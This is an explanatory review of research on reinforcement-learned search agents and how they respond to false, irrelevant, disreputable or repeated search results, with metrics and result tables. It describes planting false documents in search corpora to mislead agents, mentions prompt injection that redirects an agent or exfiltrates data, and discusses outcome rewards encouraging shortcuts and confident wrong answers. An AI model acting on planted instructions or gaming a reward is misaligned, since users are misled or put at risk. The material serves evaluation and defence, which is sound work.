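# How reinforcement-learned search agents behave when search results are misleading or false

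## What is a reinforcement-learned search agent, and how can its search results mislead it?

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, when to search again and when to answer. Some search agents, called prompted agents, are general chat models that learn about the search tool only from a prompt. Others learn to search by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, and agents trained this way are called outcome-trained agents. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) described one such agent in enough detail for later researchers to rebuild it, and much of the work on false search results uses that agent or its set-up.

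Search agents are normally trained on Wikipedia, where a passage that states an answer is usually right. Passages on the open web or in a company's document store may not be as reliable. An agent that searches these sources will eventually read something false, irrelevant or copied from a bad source, and its training may not have prepared it for that.

### One question, answered two ways

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the older way of giving a language model outside information. In a standard RAG pipeline, a search engine takes the user's question and returns a few passages, software pastes them into the prompt, and the model answers once. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) defines search agents as an extension of RAG in which the model searches repeatedly and reasons between searches.

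A question from the Search-R1 paper shows the difference. It asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's perfume named Curious was born. Reaching the answer, McComb, Mississippi, takes two steps, or "hops", because the model must identify the singer and then find her birthplace. A standard pipeline searches with the whole question. The closest passages are likely to be about the perfume, and the encyclopedia passage on it names Britney Spears without saying where she comes from. For the second hop, the model must rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights without any document. That knowledge is sometimes enough, but it can also produce a wrong answer. A model that Jin and colleagues trained to reason without a search engine took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered Houston.

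Search-R1 works in a loop. The model writes its reasoning, then a query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the model, runs the query, and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then continues writing with those passages in its context. On the perfume question, the trained agent first looked up the fragrance and found Spears's name. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb. It now had everything it needed, but it ran a third search, on the location of McComb, before answering. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as self-verification. That is a generous reading of one selected example, since the third query checked where McComb is, not whether Spears was born there.

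The loop improves accuracy on ordinary questions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the standard pipeline answered an average of 30.4% of questions correctly across seven datasets, and the best Search-R1 agent answered 43.1%. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, they scored 5.8% and 19.6%. Part of the gap must come from training itself, because the pipeline's model was not trained on these tasks. Parametric knowledge also contributes to the scores. Without any documents, the same off-the-shelf model got 40.8% on the trivia set TriviaQA, but only 3.1% on MuSiQue.

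### How Search-R1 learns to search

The training questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two public question sets, and the documents come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For each question, the model makes one or more complete attempts, called rollouts. During a rollout, a working retriever returns passages for the model's own queries, so a badly worded query can return unhelpful passages. An attempt ends when the model gives an answer or has taken four actions. If the model produces neither a usable query nor an answer, the software adds a line telling it to think again.

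A finished rollout contains both text the model wrote and text the search engine returned. Training on all of it would push the model towards reproducing Wikipedia passages, so Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved tokens (tokens are the word fragments that the model processes). Only the model's own reasoning, queries and answer then count in the update. Without the mask, the 7B agent's average fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. The model can still learn to rely on passages, because an answer copied from a passage consists of tokens the model wrote, and training reinforces it whenever it is correct.

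The reward, called exact match, is 1 if the answer string equals the reference answer after normalisation (removing differences such as capitals and punctuation) and 0 otherwise. On the perfume question, "McComb, Mississippi" receives a reward of 1. "Houston", "McComb" alone and an admission that the agent does not know all receive 0.

To turn rewards into changes in the model, Search-R1 uses one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the default, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from each point in the text; an attempt that ends better than the critic predicted becomes more likely, and one that ends worse becomes less likely. PPO also clips the size of each update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the critic and compares several attempts at the same question with one another. In the standard form, which Yang, Zeng and Li (2026),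 in *EchoSpec*, analyse, the advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Search-R1's main GRPO runs use groups of five attempts per question. Suppose that two of the five attempts at the perfume question end in "McComb, Mississippi" and the other three in "McComb", "Houston" and "I do not know". The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49, or about +1.22, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.4)/0.49, or about −0.82. If only one attempt had been correct, it would have received +2 and the other four −0.5 each. When all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

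One of the two correct attempts might have traced the singer through three searches, while the other took the answer from the first passage that mentioned a birthplace. Both would still get +1.22. Likewise, a wrong answer gets the same reward whether it came from a wild guess or a careful inquiry.

The reward formula does not penalise searches, so it does not reward speed. During the first hundred steps of Search-R1's training, the model's responses got shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer again because the model had learned to call the search engine more often.

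How much an agent searches depends heavily on the engine it trained with. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7B model with four retrievers. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching. With BM25, an older method that matches keywords, it searched more and more to make up for poor results. With a stronger retriever, which compares passages with the query by meaning, it settled on a moderate number of searches. The agents had adapted to how useful the results were, but none of the engines served deliberately false passages, so the agents had no occasion to learn anything about whether results were true.

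The same study also tested a reward for retrieval, giving a wrong answer a small bonus if the correct answer string appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages. For the 7B model trained with PPO, the average score fell from 43.4% to 41.9%. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already gives enough signal for learning to write good queries, which is plausible for a clean corpus. However, the bonus depended only on a string match, and a passage can contain the correct answer string without supporting that answer.

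### The other open agents

The experiments include several other agents, whose rewards differ more than their common label suggests. R1-Searcher (Song, Jiang and colleagues, *R1-Searcher*, 2025) first learns to use the search tool, earning half a point for searching at least once and half a point for correct format. It then learns to answer, with a reward for word overlap with the reference answer and a two-point penalty for broken format. ReSearch is another agent trained end to end on an outcome reward. ZeroSearch trains without a live search engine, using a second language model to write documents that look like search results. AutoRefine alternates its searches with explicit steps to refine the evidence found so far. ASearcher is trained for long searches with many steps. DR-Tulu writes long answers with citations and is rewarded according to rubrics, lists of grading criteria that change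 during training.

Yang and colleagues describe the rewards in this line of work as "typically exact match", but R1-Searcher uses an overlap score called F1. This is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. Against a two-word correct answer, "McComb" would earn 2 × 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.67, where exact match gives nothing. DR-Tulu, which is scored with rubrics, departs further from exact match. F1 still scores only the final answer, so it gives R1-Searcher no more reward for checking a source than Search-R1 gets. An explanation of credulity based on outcome rewards in general can therefore cover both agents, but one based on the all-or-nothing scoring of exact match can't cover R1-Searcher.

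### Five kinds of bad result

Search results can mislead an agent in several ways, and an agent may cope with one but fail at another. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern the perfume question.

| Kind of result | Invented example | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A passage on the history of glass perfume bottles | The text itself: it does not address the query |
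| False | A sober biographical page that puts Spears's birth in Baton Rouge, Louisiana | Another source, or parametric knowledge |
| Contradictory | Two passages in the same search, one naming McComb and the other Baton Rouge | The conflict is visible, but not which side is right |
| Disreputable but possibly true | A gossip site, all capitals and exclamation marks, that names McComb | Style and web address, which bear on trust and do not settle the fact |
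| One false claim in many copies | Eight differently worded pages that all name Baton Rouge, and a single biography that names McComb | Tracing the claim to its origin; counting pages points the wrong way |

Rousseau and colleagues separately vary the first, second and fourth of these rows in their experiments, calling them relevance, factuality and trustworthiness. One of their sample documents describes Debussy's orchestral music accurately in the style of a clickbait site. Another, written like an encyclopedia entry, falsely describes him as a Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. The separation matters because an agent that judged by style would reject the accurate document and accept the false one. In their contradictory condition, each search returns a correct document half of the time and a false one otherwise.

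*EchoSpec* studies the case in the last row. Yang and colleagues define an echo as a paraphrased copy of a claim that adds no independent support. Syndicated news, aggregator sites and machine-generated pages produce many echoes, often with no intent to deceive. But the primary evidence, the passage that both states and supports the true answer, may exist only once.

Misleading search results are a different problem from hidden instructions, usually called prompt injection, where a page contains text meant to make the agent do something else, such as abandon the question or send data somewhere. An agent can defend against prompt injection by treating everything on a page as material to read and never as a command. But it could follow that rule perfectly and still answer Baton Rouge, because a false birthplace is the kind of information it was looking for, not a command.

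### Two opposite expectations

Search agents should arguably be hard to mislead, because they can search again, whereas a standard pipeline gets only one set of passages. Rousseau and colleagues point out that in their mixed condition the correct documents all draw on the same evidence, while nothing makes the false ones agree with each other, so an agent that searches several times can in principle pick out the answer that keeps recurring. For illustration, if each search returns one document, half of the documents are true and no two false ones agree, then an agent that waits until it has seen the same answer twice will never settle on a false one. The chance that it has seen the true answer at least twice is 50% after three searches, 89% after six and 99% after ten.

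The argument depends on false documents disagreeing with one another, but echoes, which are copies of the same false claim, agree. If the corpus contains eight copies and each search returns three passages, the first three passages can all give Baton Rouge as the answer. An agent that waits for agreement then gives the wrong answer after its first search.

Outcome training might instead make an agent more credulous, and so easier to mislead than the model it started from. Yang and colleagues argue that clean question-answering corpora never separate repetition from evidence, so an agent has no occasion to learn the difference, and that exact match rewards it for stopping at the first passage that states an answer. Search-R1 made more searches as its training progressed, which counts against the simplest version of this argument, that the agent just learns to hurry. But an agent can learn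 to search more because multi-hop questions require it, and still never learn to doubt what it finds, since doubt brings no reward on a clean corpus. A two-hop question also uses up half of a four-action budget before any checking begins.

Repeated searching may help against scattered errors but fail against a false claim that many pages repeat, so both expectations could be right. A test has to measure these cases separately. It also has to account for parametric knowledge, because an agent that answers McComb after reading only false pages may have weighed the evidence well or may already have known the answer.

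## How do researchers measure whether an agent was misled?

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have been misled by a false page, or it may have erred for some other reason. To tell these apart, researchers run the same question at least twice, once with ordinary search results and once with a planted document, which they add to see how the agent responds. The result depends on how they present the document to the agent and on which questions and kinds of answers they count.

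### Four ways to plant a document

Researchers can add documents to the corpus that the agent searches. Yang and colleagues do this with 21 million Wikipedia passages, under Search-R1's limits on passages and searches. They add one, three or eight texts that repeat a false claim. As a control, they add the same texts with the true answer swapped in, so the agent can't tell which claim is true from the wording or the number of copies. They can also remove evidence by hiding the primary passage, querying the search engine again, and hiding any related passage that still gives the answer. If the answer still appears after four rounds, they discard the question.

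With this method, the planted document has to rank high enough to appear in the results, as it would in a real search engine. If false pages fill the top places, the agent never sees the true passage, even though it is still in the corpus. A wrong answer may then reflect missing evidence more than poor judgement. The planted document may also fail to appear. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) added one false passage per question to a corpus of 2.68 million, and when that passage was ordinary false prose, it reached the top ten for only about 61.5% of questions. The main unrealistic feature of the method is the corpus. Rankings don't shift in a frozen copy of Wikipedia, and Yang and colleagues' agents get no information about a passage's source that could help them judge it.

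*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the live web instead. The researchers append one generated page to the top five results of a real Google search, but only on the agent's first search. Later searches return only genuine pages. The planted page doesn't replace any genuine result, so it can mislead the agent without removing accurate information. However, every agent receives the page, even if a real search engine would never have ranked it. Dong and colleagues chose not to push pages up the real rankings because ordinary users would have found them too.

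They kept a test case only if a baseline agent, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, produced the unwanted outcome with the planted page but not without it. This removes cases that could never have worked, but it also means that a high failure rate does not measure how often a typical bad page would mislead an agent. Only 60 of the 300 cases concern misinformation; the rest cover prompt injection, advertising, bias and harmful output.

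Rousseau and colleagues replace the search engine with a language model that writes one document of about 100 words in reply to each query. A random draw, with probabilities that the experimenters set, determines whether the document should look trustworthy, be relevant and be factual. This gives the experimenters very tight control, so at 0% factuality the agent will not find a reliable source however long it searches. Three annotators judged a sample of 50 documents and agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time on trustworthiness and 85.5% on factuality. Nearly all the disagreements on factuality concerned documents that were meant to be true, so even the "fully factual" condition may contain some errors.

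In this set-up, each search returns only one document, so the agent never sees two conflicting documents side by side. The false documents may also disagree with each other, so there is no single planted answer to look for in the agent's reply. The experimenters can count wrong answers but can't tell directly how many came from the false documents.

The fourth method is to build a closed miniature web. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four worlds of about 20 sites each. The worlds contain thousands of linked articles, each labeled for credibility and accuracy. On the agent's first query, they put one false article at the top of the results. The agent sees titles, snippets and domains, and must open an article to read it. They ran each of 587 questions ten times with the false article and ten times without it. People who tried a small sample from one world got 98% right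 without the false article and 93% with it, so the task is feasible.

About 43% of the sites in these worlds have low credibility by design, and both conditions contain false claims. The comparison therefore measures the effect of one false article ranked first, not the effect of misinformation in general. Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that their generated prose may be more uniform than prose on the real web, and their worlds contain only text.

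The choice of method also limits which agents the findings apply to. Yang et al. and Rousseau et al. tested outcome-trained agents alongside general models. The other three studies tested only prompted agents and pipelines built on general models.

### Deference, reach and attack success

Yang and colleagues' main measure is conditional deference. It starts from the questions that the agent answers correctly on the clean corpus and asks how many of them switch to the planted answer:

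$$\text{conditional deference} = \frac{\text{correct when clean, planted answer when false documents are added}}{\text{correct when clean}}$$

Suppose an agent answers 40 questions correctly on the clean corpus. After the experimenters add false documents, it gives the planted answer to 22, stays correct on 10, and abstains or makes some other mistake on 8. Its conditional deference is 22/40, or 55%, but it has lost 30 of its 40 correct answers, or 75%. An agent can therefore lower its deference by abstaining more, without answering correctly more often.

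Evidence reach is the share of runs in which the agent retrieves the primary evidence. Measuring it alongside deference shows whether an agent retrieved that evidence and rejected it or never retrieved it. Reach also depends on which questions are included. For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model with eight echoes, Yang and colleagues report a reach of 20.1% among questions it had answered correctly on the clean corpus, but 7.1% in their main results, which appear to cover all questions.

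Most other studies report an attack success rate, a term that covers several measures. Dong and colleagues define it as the share of all trials in which a judging model, using a checklist, finds the unwanted outcome in the agent's response. Korn counts an attack as successful if the response conveys the planted answer and does not give the correct one, and reports the rate over four sets of questions.

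An invented example shows how much this choice matters. An experimenter plants one false document for each of 100 questions. On the clean corpus, the agent answers 80 of the questions correctly. In the attacked run, it retrieves the false document for 60, of which 50 are among the 80 it had answered correctly. The attack succeeds on 30 questions, distributed as follows:

| | Correct when clean | Not correct when clean | Total |
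|---|---|---|---|
| False document retrieved | 20 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 28 of 60 |
| False document not retrieved | 0 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
| Total | 20 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 30 of 100 |

The same run now yields four attack success rates:

- Over all questions, it is 30/100, or 30%. This is the overall rate at which the system gives planted answers, including any luck the attacker has with retrieval.
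- Over questions where the agent retrieved the false document, it is 28/60, or about 47%. This isolates what happens once the document is in front of the model.
- Over questions the agent answers correctly when clean, it is 20/80, or 25%. Korn considers this the fairest basis for comparing systems, because it leaves out questions that a system would have got wrong anyway. Conditional deference uses the same denominator.
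- Over questions that meet both conditions, it is 20/50, or 40%. This shows how often the document fools a working system that actually meets it.

The table correctly shows two successes without retrieval. An agent can arrive at the planted answer by itself, especially if the experimenters chose a plausible wrong answer. Korn also judges retrieval by the agent's first search alone, so an agent that finds the false document on its second search counts as not having retrieved it.

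Korn's figures vary about as widely. For a standard pipeline and an ordinary false passage, the rate ranges from 30.7% to 52.1%, depending on the denominator. When the search engine returns the false document for almost every question, the first two rates coincide, and so do the last two. He also cut the set of questions from 3,452 to 921 beforehand, mostly by requiring that correct evidence appear in the top ten results of a clean search. His rates therefore describe how systems handle a contradiction when good evidence is easy to find.

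### Giving credit for not answering

An attack success rate treats an honest "I do not know" the same as a correct answer, since the attack failed in both cases. Plain accuracy treats it the same as a confident falsehood. Rousseau and colleagues avoid both by sorting each run into one of five outcomes:

- correct;
- incorrect, meaning a confident wrong answer;
- abstained, meaning that the agent said it did not know or lacked enough information;
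- search budget exhausted, after 100 searches without an answer;
- no valid answer, usually because the agent broke the required format.

They then combine the outcomes into a reliability-aware score, in which the value of abstaining depends on how bad the documents were. Let ρ be the observed share of trustworthy documents, times the share of relevant ones, times the share of factual ones. Each run scores

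$$\text{RAS} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if correct} \\ 1-\rho & \text{if the agent abstained or exhausted its budget} \\ 0 & \text{if incorrect or without a valid answer} \end{cases}$$

For example, if every document is trustworthy and relevant but only half are factual, ρ = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If an agent gets 40 of 100 runs right, abstains on 20, exhausts its budget on 10, gets 25 wrong and gives no valid answer on 5, its average score is (40 + (20 + 10) × 0.5)/100 = 0.55. An agent that abstained on every question without reading anything would score 0.50.

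An agent that always abstains scores 1 − ρ. This is rightly 0 when every document is reliable. When none are, the agent gets the maximum score of 1 and beats any agent that tries to answer and is sometimes wrong. A high score with unreliable documents may reflect good judgement or a fixed habit of refusing, and the only way to tell which is to check the same agent's score with reliable documents.

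Including trustworthiness in ρ is also debatable. If every document is true and relevant but comes from a disreputable-looking site, ρ is 0 and an agent that abstains receives full marks, even though the documents contained the correct answer. Rousseau and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent should not have to rely on a source that looks unreliable. They also concede that a clear statement of uncertainty may deserve more credit than a hundred fruitless searches, and they treat the score as a summary to read alongside the five outcomes.

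### Traps in reading the scores

An agent that answers from memory can appear to have resisted false documents. To measure how common such answers were, Rousseau and colleagues removed the search tool. Search-R1 still answered 32% of their HotpotQA questions correctly, but none of those from BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder set built for web research. On HotpotQA, it scored 73% on questions that compare two things, where a guess has a fair chance of being right, and 21% on questions that require tracing a chain of facts. A HotpotQA score under false evidence is therefore hard to interpret without a no-search baseline.

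Other researchers try to prevent models from answering from memory. Shah and Ozgur discard any question that a strong model answers without tools, and Dong and colleagues set their cases after the tested models' training data ends. Conditional deference does not control for memory, so its score includes questions that the agent may have answered correctly on the clean corpus because it remembered the answer.

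Language-model judges are fairly dependable on narrow questions. Dong and colleagues report over 95% agreement between their checklist-guided judge and human reviewers. It is harder to judge whether a response has noticed a contradiction between its sources, because a correct answer that mentions some other detail or date can look like one that flags a conflict. Korn's judge matched human labels on 86.5% of responses, yet only about half of the detections it reported were real. Detections are rare, so a modest number of false alarms can double the reported rate while overall agreement stays high. A study that relies on such a judge will tend to overstate how often agents notice contradictions.

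Conditional scores can also be based on very few questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents answered only about 17% to 34% of the questions correctly on the clean corpus, partly because the questions are hard and partly because exact match is strict. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B model got roughly 200 of 1,114 right, and its conditional deference is calculated from only those 200. At a deference of about 60%, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus seven points. Each agent also has its own set of clean-correct questions, so a gap of a few points between two agents may come from differences in the questions rather than in the agents.

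## What do trained agents do when the documents they receive are false, irrelevant or from dubious sources?

Rousseau and colleagues tested 12 systems with their simulated search engine, in which a language model writes one document for each query. In the baseline condition, every document looks trustworthy, addresses the query and is true. In each of the other six conditions, one of these properties drops to 50% or 0% of documents while the other two stay at 100%. Each system answers 400 questions per condition, 200 from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, so the sampling error on most of the percentages below is about four or five points either way.

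Half of the systems use open models trained for search. Search-R1 is the clearest case of an outcome-trained agent. AutoRefine and ASearcher also build on Qwen2.5 models. Rousseau's team trained SpiqaDR, a small agent, on questions about machine-learning papers. Its reward multiplied scores for finding the right papers, matching a reference answer and keeping to the format. DR-Tulu, which learned from rubrics, appears twice, once as released and once with software that closes its reasoning block as soon as it opens. The other six systems are prompted agents that use OpenAI's small models GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

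Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of confident wrong ones. In the remaining runs, the system abstained, used up its 100 searches or gave no valid answer.

| System | Reliable documents | All disreputable but true | All irrelevant | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (7B) | 80.2 / 19.5 | 79.0 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 79.2 | 10.5 / 89.5 |
| AutoRefine (3B) | 67.4 / 14.4 | 70.2 / 16.0 | 7.1 / 31.1 | 6.5 / 65.0 |
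| SpiqaDR (3B) | 61.0 / 30.5 | 63.7 / 29.8 | 4.5 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 79.8 |
| ASearcher (7B) | 16.5 / 41.5 | 17.8 / 44.0 | 7.0 / 42.8 | 11.5 / 45.8 |
| DR-Tulu (8B) | 59.8 / 28.4 | 40.9 / 20.5 | 11.6 / 33.8 | 11.1 / 59.1 |
| DR-Tulu, no reasoning | 55.1 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 21.6 | 11.8 / 73.9 | 7.3 / 66.9 |
| GPT-5-nano, low | 72.8 / 19.5 | 59.2 / 23.0 | 27.3 / 37.2 | 23.0 / 45.2 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium | 82.8 / 13.8 | 76.0 / 10.2 | 23.2 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 44.0 |
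| GPT-5-nano, high | 79.0 / 12.2 | 69.5 / 7.0 | 19.0 / 14.0 | 22.5 / 30.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, low | 71.0 / 15.0 | 62.0 / 15.5 | 31.2 / 24.8 | 29.0 / 26.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium | 81.0 / 12.0 | 68.0 / 11.5 | 31.2 / 23.2 | 30.5 / 32.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 63.2 / 3.8 | 33.0 / 4.0 | 24.0 / 5.2 | 24.2 / 8.2 |

The baseline is much easier than real web research because the simulator writes its true documents from the evidence supplied with each question. Search-R1 scored 80.2% over both sets, so it got at least 60% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions right.

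ASearcher's results are hard to use because the agent is probably poorly suited to this set-up, whatever the quality of the documents. It scored 16.5% with perfect documents, the same as it would have scored without search (33% on HotpotQA and 0% on BrowseComp-Plus). It gave no valid answer in 42% of its baseline runs.

### Disreputable sources

The simulator makes a document look untrustworthy by giving it a domain from a public list of unreliable websites and writing it as clickbait, but keeps the content true. Search-R1 answered 80.2% of questions correctly when no documents looked untrustworthy, 78.2% when half did and 79.0% when all did. The accuracy of AutoRefine, SpiqaDR and ASearcher changed just as little.

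The GPT-5 systems became more cautious. At low effort, GPT-5-mini abstained in 22.5% of runs, up from 14.0%. At high effort, it kept searching, and the share of runs that used up the budget rose from 32.0% to 62.7%. Its correct answers fell by almost half, but its wrong answers hardly increased. DR-Tulu also lost correct answers, mostly because it broke the required format more often.

Every document here was true, so an agent that ignored the clickbait style got the right answer. The result shows that Search-R1 doesn't respond to the appearance of a source, which is unsurprising after training on Wikipedia alone, but it doesn't show that this leads to mistakes. To test that, experimenters would have to make disreputable documents false more often than reputable ones, and Rousseau and colleagues varied only one property at a time.

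The cautious systems also could not benefit from their caution in the simulator. When sources looked bad, the GPT-5 systems and DR-Tulu more often named a particular website in their queries, and slightly more often added words such as "official". On the real web, that might have led them to a better page. The simulator sets how trustworthy a document will look before it processes the query, so a query naming Wikipedia could only return more clickbait. The condition therefore probably exaggerates the disadvantage of distrusting sources.

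### Irrelevant documents

When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1's wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. (The paper's running text gives the starting figure as 10.5%, but only 19.5% is consistent with the other outcomes.)

These documents are irrelevant but contain no deliberate falsehoods. In one published example, a query about Debussy's orchestration returns an accurate paragraph on a siege of Sparta. The agent must therefore have guessed its wrong answers from memory or taken them from unrelated pages. Before answering, it searched more than usual on HotpotQA and used all 100 searches in 6.2% of runs, but it did not abstain in any of the 400 runs.

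Other systems failed in different ways. SpiqaDR gave a wrong answer in more than half of runs and abstained in 38.0%. AutoRefine mostly failed to format its answers correctly, giving no valid answer in 61.9% of runs. GPT-5-mini abstained in 44.0% of runs at low effort and exhausted its budget in 70.0% at high effort.

Accuracy fell much less when only half of the documents were irrelevant, and Search-R1 still answered 67.0% of questions correctly. An agent that recognises a useless result can search again, and here the next document has an even chance of being useful.

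### False documents and the role of memory

False documents, which appear to answer the query, were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. When all the documents were false, Search-R1 gave a wrong answer in 89.5% of runs and again never abstained. SpiqaDR's abstention rate fell to 15.2%, and GPT-5-nano at medium effort was wrong in 44.0% of runs, compared with 23.8% when the documents were irrelevant.

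When the 12 systems received only false documents, almost all their correct answers were on HotpotQA, where they averaged 33.8% accuracy, compared with 0.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. With true documents from disreputable sources, they averaged 69.7% on HotpotQA and 43.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, so they could answer many BrowseComp-Plus questions when the evidence was true.

Rousseau and colleagues' no-search control suggests that memory is the explanation. Without any documents, the GPT-5 systems answered 54% to 69% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and the trained agents answered 19% to 33%. No system got more than 2% on BrowseComp-Plus. Correct HotpotQA answers in the all-false condition therefore come mostly from memory, and the GPT-5 systems could answer more questions that way.

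One way to allow for this is to compare each agent's score after reading false documents with its score without any documents. Search-R1's 10.5% over both sets corresponds to about 21% on HotpotQA, if nearly all of its successes were there. It scored 32% without documents, so it lost about a third of the answers it could otherwise give. AutoRefine lost about half, falling from 25% to roughly 13%. GPT-5-mini at medium effort had a much smaller loss, from 65.5% to 60%. DR-Tulu is an exception among the trained agents, scoring higher after reading false documents (about 22%) than without any (18.5%).

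Whenever Search-R1 missed the correct answer, it stated a wrong one, while GPT-5-mini at medium effort did so in fewer than half of its misses and otherwise abstained or ran out of searches. A larger memory does not directly explain this difference, but it could have contributed, because a model that knows a fact may notice that a document contradicts it. Memory offers little such help on BrowseComp-Plus, where the 12 systems on average abstained in 33.5% of runs and gave confident wrong answers in 41.3%.

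### When half of the documents are false

When half of the documents are true, an agent that keeps searching can look for the answer that recurs, because the false documents may not agree. The 50% condition therefore tests whether agents compare documents, but not whether they can resist the same false answer repeated across documents.

If one document decided each answer and the agent always believed it, the agent would perform as it does with reliable documents on half of the questions and as it does with false ones on the other half. Its accuracy would then be midway between the two. The table uses this midpoint as a rough yardstick for the accuracy that several systems achieved on both datasets together.

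| System | Midpoint, % correct | Actual, % correct | Actual, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.4 | 51.0 | 49.0 |
| AutoRefine | 37.0 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| SpiqaDR | 32.9 | 33.5 | 53.5 |
| DR-Tulu | 35.5 | 43.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium | 53.3 | 66.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, high | 50.8 | 67.0 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium | 55.8 | 68.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 43.7 | 40.8 | 4.8 |

AutoRefine and SpiqaDR score almost the same as an agent that believes one document would. Search-R1 does slightly better, and the GPT-5 systems at medium effort beat the midpoint by about 13 points. GPT-5-mini at high effort falls below the midpoint only because it used up its budget in 53.0% of runs.

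The baseline is too high for questions that need two facts. If Search-R1 needed two true documents for every answer and believed whatever it read, it would score only about 28%, so its actual score of 51.0% could partly reflect cross-checking. However, most of the trained agents search only a few times, and their search counts barely change when document quality falls. An agent that reads one or two documents has little chance to see the same answer repeated.

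### The averaged score

Rousseau and colleagues also combine the three dimensions in their reliability-aware score, which gives credit for not answering when documents are bad. When the degraded property is at 0%, Search-R1 averages 0.37, down from 0.80 in the baseline. It scores 0.79 with disreputable sources, but only 0.21 with irrelevant documents and 0.11 with false ones.

The reported scores for the GPT-5 systems range from 0.84 to 0.97, but the reported outcome counts imply lower ones. GPT-5-nano at low effort is listed at 0.84, yet it gave wrong answers in 35% of these runs, and a wrong answer scores zero, so its score can't exceed 0.65. Recalculated from the outcomes, the six GPT-5 scores range from 0.65 to 0.94, while Search-R1's remains 0.37.

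Part of the remaining gap comes from the disreputable-source condition, where an agent gets full marks for declining to use true information. In that condition, GPT-5-mini at high effort scores 0.96 with 33.0% of its answers correct, while Search-R1 scores 0.79 with 79.0% correct. Excluding the condition makes the comparison fairer and even less favourable to Search-R1, which then averages 0.16, against 0.59 to 0.93 for the GPT-5 systems.

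### Does more reasoning help?

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium made both GPT-5 models more accurate in every condition where at least half of the documents were relevant and true. With half of the documents false, for example, GPT-5-nano went from 54.5% correct to 66.5%. High effort did not clearly improve accuracy further, and it made GPT-5-mini less accurate because the model so often ran out of searches. With all documents false, GPT-5-nano's accuracy stayed at about 23% at every level of effort, but its wrong answers fell from 45.2% of runs at low effort to 30.5% at high effort, mostly because more long searches ended without an answer. With irrelevant documents, closing DR-Tulu's reasoning block also left accuracy unchanged, but it raised wrong answers from 33.8% to 73.9% and reduced format failures from 36.1% to 3.3%.

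A benchmark of general models gives a less favourable picture of reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 prompted models in *AgentNoiseBench*, with reasoning on and off where a model offered both. For search, they used HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar multi-hop set, and corrupted the search tool's results with outages, missing text, errors, misleading content and irrelevant padding. They tuned the corruption against one strong reference agent but kept every task solvable.

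Wang and colleagues report an average fall of 16.8% on the search tasks, though the scores they list imply a slightly larger one, from about 36% correct to 29%. Reasoning models were usually no more robust. Qwen3-Max's score fell from 31% to 24% without its reasoning mode and from 49% to 33% with it. After reading the models' reasoning, Wang and colleagues concluded that the models often treat noise as a meaningful clue and build an argument around it.

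The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues measure robustness by how far a model's score falls. Qwen3-Max's score fell further with its reasoning mode on, but the model was still more accurate than with the mode off. Their scores count only successes, so a model that abstains more often when results are bad scores no better than one that answers wrongly. The search scores also combine false content with tool failures, so they can't isolate the damage done by false content. None of the 24 models is an open agent like Search-R1, so the benchmark can't measure how outcome training affects robustness.

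### Is the reward to blame?

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome lets search agents take shortcuts and hallucinate, and that reinforcing such attempts makes the agents less robust. Search-R1's behaviour in *DeepStress* fits this explanation, since exact match gives no credit for abstaining and Search-R1 almost never abstains.

But the comparison with GPT-5 can't establish the cause, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. The trained agents have 3 to 8 billion parameters and come from different model families. They write their queries between text markers, whereas the GPT-5 systems use OpenAI's built-in function calls. Search-R1 was trained with three passages per query and at most four actions, but in this test it gets one document at a time and up to 100 searches. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained GPT-5, so those models may also have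 learned to search from outcome rewards.

The trained agents' robustness doesn't consistently track the type of reward either. DR-Tulu's rubrics cover far more than a short answer string, yet its average reliability-aware score at 0% quality is 0.30, below Search-R1's. Format failures account for some of that, but the broader reward clearly did not make DR-Tulu robust.

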